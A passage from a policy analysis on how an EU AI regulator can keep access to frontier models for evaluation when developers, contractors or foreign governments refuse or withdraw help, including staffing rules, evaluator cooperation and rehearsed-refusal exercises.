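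A cooling-off year could cost an AI engineer $1 million in lost earnings, which would put many people off joining the regulator. The regulator could keep paying their salary during that year, but someone who worked for three years would cost four years' pay. There are also so few leading developers that an engineer who had tested all their models might be barred from working for any of them. It would be cheaper to assign each engineer to two or three developers and apply the ban only to those.

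Rotation is useful where officials work inside a company for a long time. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading developers, as Martino Lena notes. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission generally moves its resident inspectors at power plants after seven years at most. An AI regulator would probably need a shorter limit, though it would lose some knowledge of the company's systems with each move. The AI Office plans to discuss rotation and cooling-off periods for outside evaluators at a workshop in January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants*.

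Contractors have the same conflict when they also work for developers, but excluding them all would leave the Commission with few experts. The Commission could instead pay one evaluator to take no work from developers. At the contractor's rates above, a team of six would cost $4.5 million a year. The planned EU evaluation capacity could have this conflict too, because it will help developers comply with the rules that the AI Office enforces. The Office should be able to commission tests from it without the developer's agreement.

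A secure site on a commercial cloud depends on the cloud operator. Three non-European companies hold more than 70% of the EU's cloud market, and European companies' share has fallen from about 29% in 2017 to about 15%, according to The Record's *EU unveils cyber plan to reduce reliance on foreign AI systems*. But a regulator that needs only 64 chips can buy them, rent them from a smaller European operator or reserve part of a public supercomputer. Scientists from many institutions share those supercomputers, so the regulator would need a separate area for a developer's weights.

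None of this helps if a foreign government forbids the developer to give access. A ban on testing alone is worse than a complete export ban, because Europeans can still buy a model that their regulators can't test. A model that Europeans can't buy needs less checking in Europe, although criminals elsewhere may still use it against European targets. The White House's September request had the effect of a testing ban in Britain, because it covered the institute's tests but not sales to customers.

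The Commission's planned guidance on access to AI models that can hack will include measures for when a developer or a foreign government withdraws access. The guidance covers access for cyber defence and imposes no new duties on developers, so the AI Office needs its own plan for enforcement. The Office could negotiate a standing exemption for named officials before any dispute begins. Washington would probably want something in return, such as its own security checks on those officials, which would narrow an already small pool of recruits.

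### Help from other countries' evaluators

If a regulator can't test a model, a government evaluator abroad may already have done so. Public institutes cooperate through an international network whose members include the EU, the United States, Britain, Japan and South Korea. In the network's third joint exercise, in July 2025, the EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests on AI agents, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

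Test designs are the easiest thing to share because they usually contain no developer's secrets. A well-designed test can save a regulator months of work, but the regulator still needs access to a model to run it on, and an evaluator normally can't lend its own. Results are harder to share because the developer may have given access on condition that the results stay confidential.

Most evaluators also depend on the developer's goodwill. If developers knew that everything they showed the British institute would go to the AI Office, some would show it less, so the institute might reasonably prefer to send the Office only warnings of serious danger.

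A warning would still be valuable, because the AI Office could use it to open its own evaluation, as it could with a finding from ENISA. The Office would have to repeat the test anyway before imposing a fine, because the developer has a right to challenge the evidence and a foreign institute might not agree to explain its methods in a European court.

Foreign help is least reliable when the American government causes the refusal, because it can restrict its own evaluator and put pressure on the developers that supply the other countries' evaluators. Sharing works better when a single developer refuses a single regulator for its own reasons. Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI, and Uuk summarises an open letter urging the EU to support it. A permanent body could agree on the terms of sharing in advance, but governments would still decide whether to honour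 them.

### Rehearsing a refusal

A fallback that nobody has tried can fail when it is needed, as Silicon Valley Bank's did in March 2023. On 9 March its customers withdrew $42 billion. The bank tried to borrow from the Federal Reserve but couldn't move enough collateral there in time, and regulators closed it the next day. The Federal Reserve's review found that the bank had not tested this borrowing in 2022.

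American nuclear regulators test each power plant's defences at least once every three years by having a trained team stage a mock attack. If the attackers expose a serious weakness, the plant has to correct it or add temporary protection before the inspectors leave.

These exercises have also had problems. In 2004 the industry chose Wackenhut, a security company that guarded about half of the country's nuclear plants, to supply the mock attackers, so the company would sometimes be testing its own guards. The following year Congress told the regulator to deal with such conflicts of interest. Government investigators found that guards at a nuclear weapons site in Tennessee had seen simulations of the planned attacks shortly before a 2003 exercise.

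An AI regulator could rehearse a refusal by giving a real team an invented case. A few officials outside the team secretly choose which helper will refuse, such as the contractor who runs the tests. The contractor's director then sends a letter withdrawing from the case because of a conflict of interest. The team has to find a replacement, get it through security, give it access to a model and produce a result. An open-weight model works well because the exercise then needs no developer's consent. The replacement should first repeat a test with a known answer, so that the regulator can tell whether the fallback gives correct results.

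The main thing to measure is time. The figures below are invented, but they show where a regulator could save most of it.

| Stage | Days at the first exercise | Days after preparation | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the refusal | 15 | 5 | Each request has a fixed deadline |
| Decide to switch | 10 | 2 | One named official can decide |
| Sign a contract | 40 | 3 | The replacement has already agreed to standard terms |
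| Finish security checks | 30 | 0 | The replacement has already passed them |
| Set up and repeat a known test | 15 | 10 | The tests are stored on the regulator's site |
| **Total** | **110** | **20** | |

Real delays vary even more. The Next Web reports that ENISA could test GPT-6 Astra about a week after its release but waited five months after Anthropic's first announcement for access to a Mythos model. A regulator should plan for a five-month wait, since a developer under investigation has little reason to grant access quickly.

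Some rehearsed refusals should be less obvious than a letter. The organisers could slow the team's test account to a tenth of its normal speed, or have a lawyer ask for one more meeting every week. If the team is still waiting after a month, its deadlines are too weak. Another exercise could cut off every American helper on the same day. The organisers should also involve senior officials, because the engineers' skill won't help if their superiors drop the case. For example, someone could play a trade negotiator who asks the officials to postpone the case until after a summit.

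A rehearsal can't fully reproduce a real refusal, because a contractor who is pretending to refuse has no money at stake and will probably help if the exercise gets stuck. To make the exercise more realistic, the regulator could pay an outside lawyer to obstruct the team by any legal means. At the salaries above, two weeks of work for a team of six would cost about $42,000, a small part of the cost of one evaluation.

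Some signs that a regime works only on paper are visible without an exercise. For example, nobody has spoken to the replacement for a year, its security clearance has expired, the fallback uses the same cloud account as the main route, or officials disagree about who can order the switch. The regulator may also have a power it has never used, even on a willing developer. After an exercise, the worst sign is a report that describes the same weakness as the previous one. A perfect score every time is also suspicious, because it usually means the exercise was too easy or the team knew what was coming.

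The regulator should publish how often it holds exercises and how long switching to replacements took, but not which helpers have no replacement. Developers would learn that refusing to help delays the regulator by perhaps 20 days, without learning whose refusal would delay it longer.
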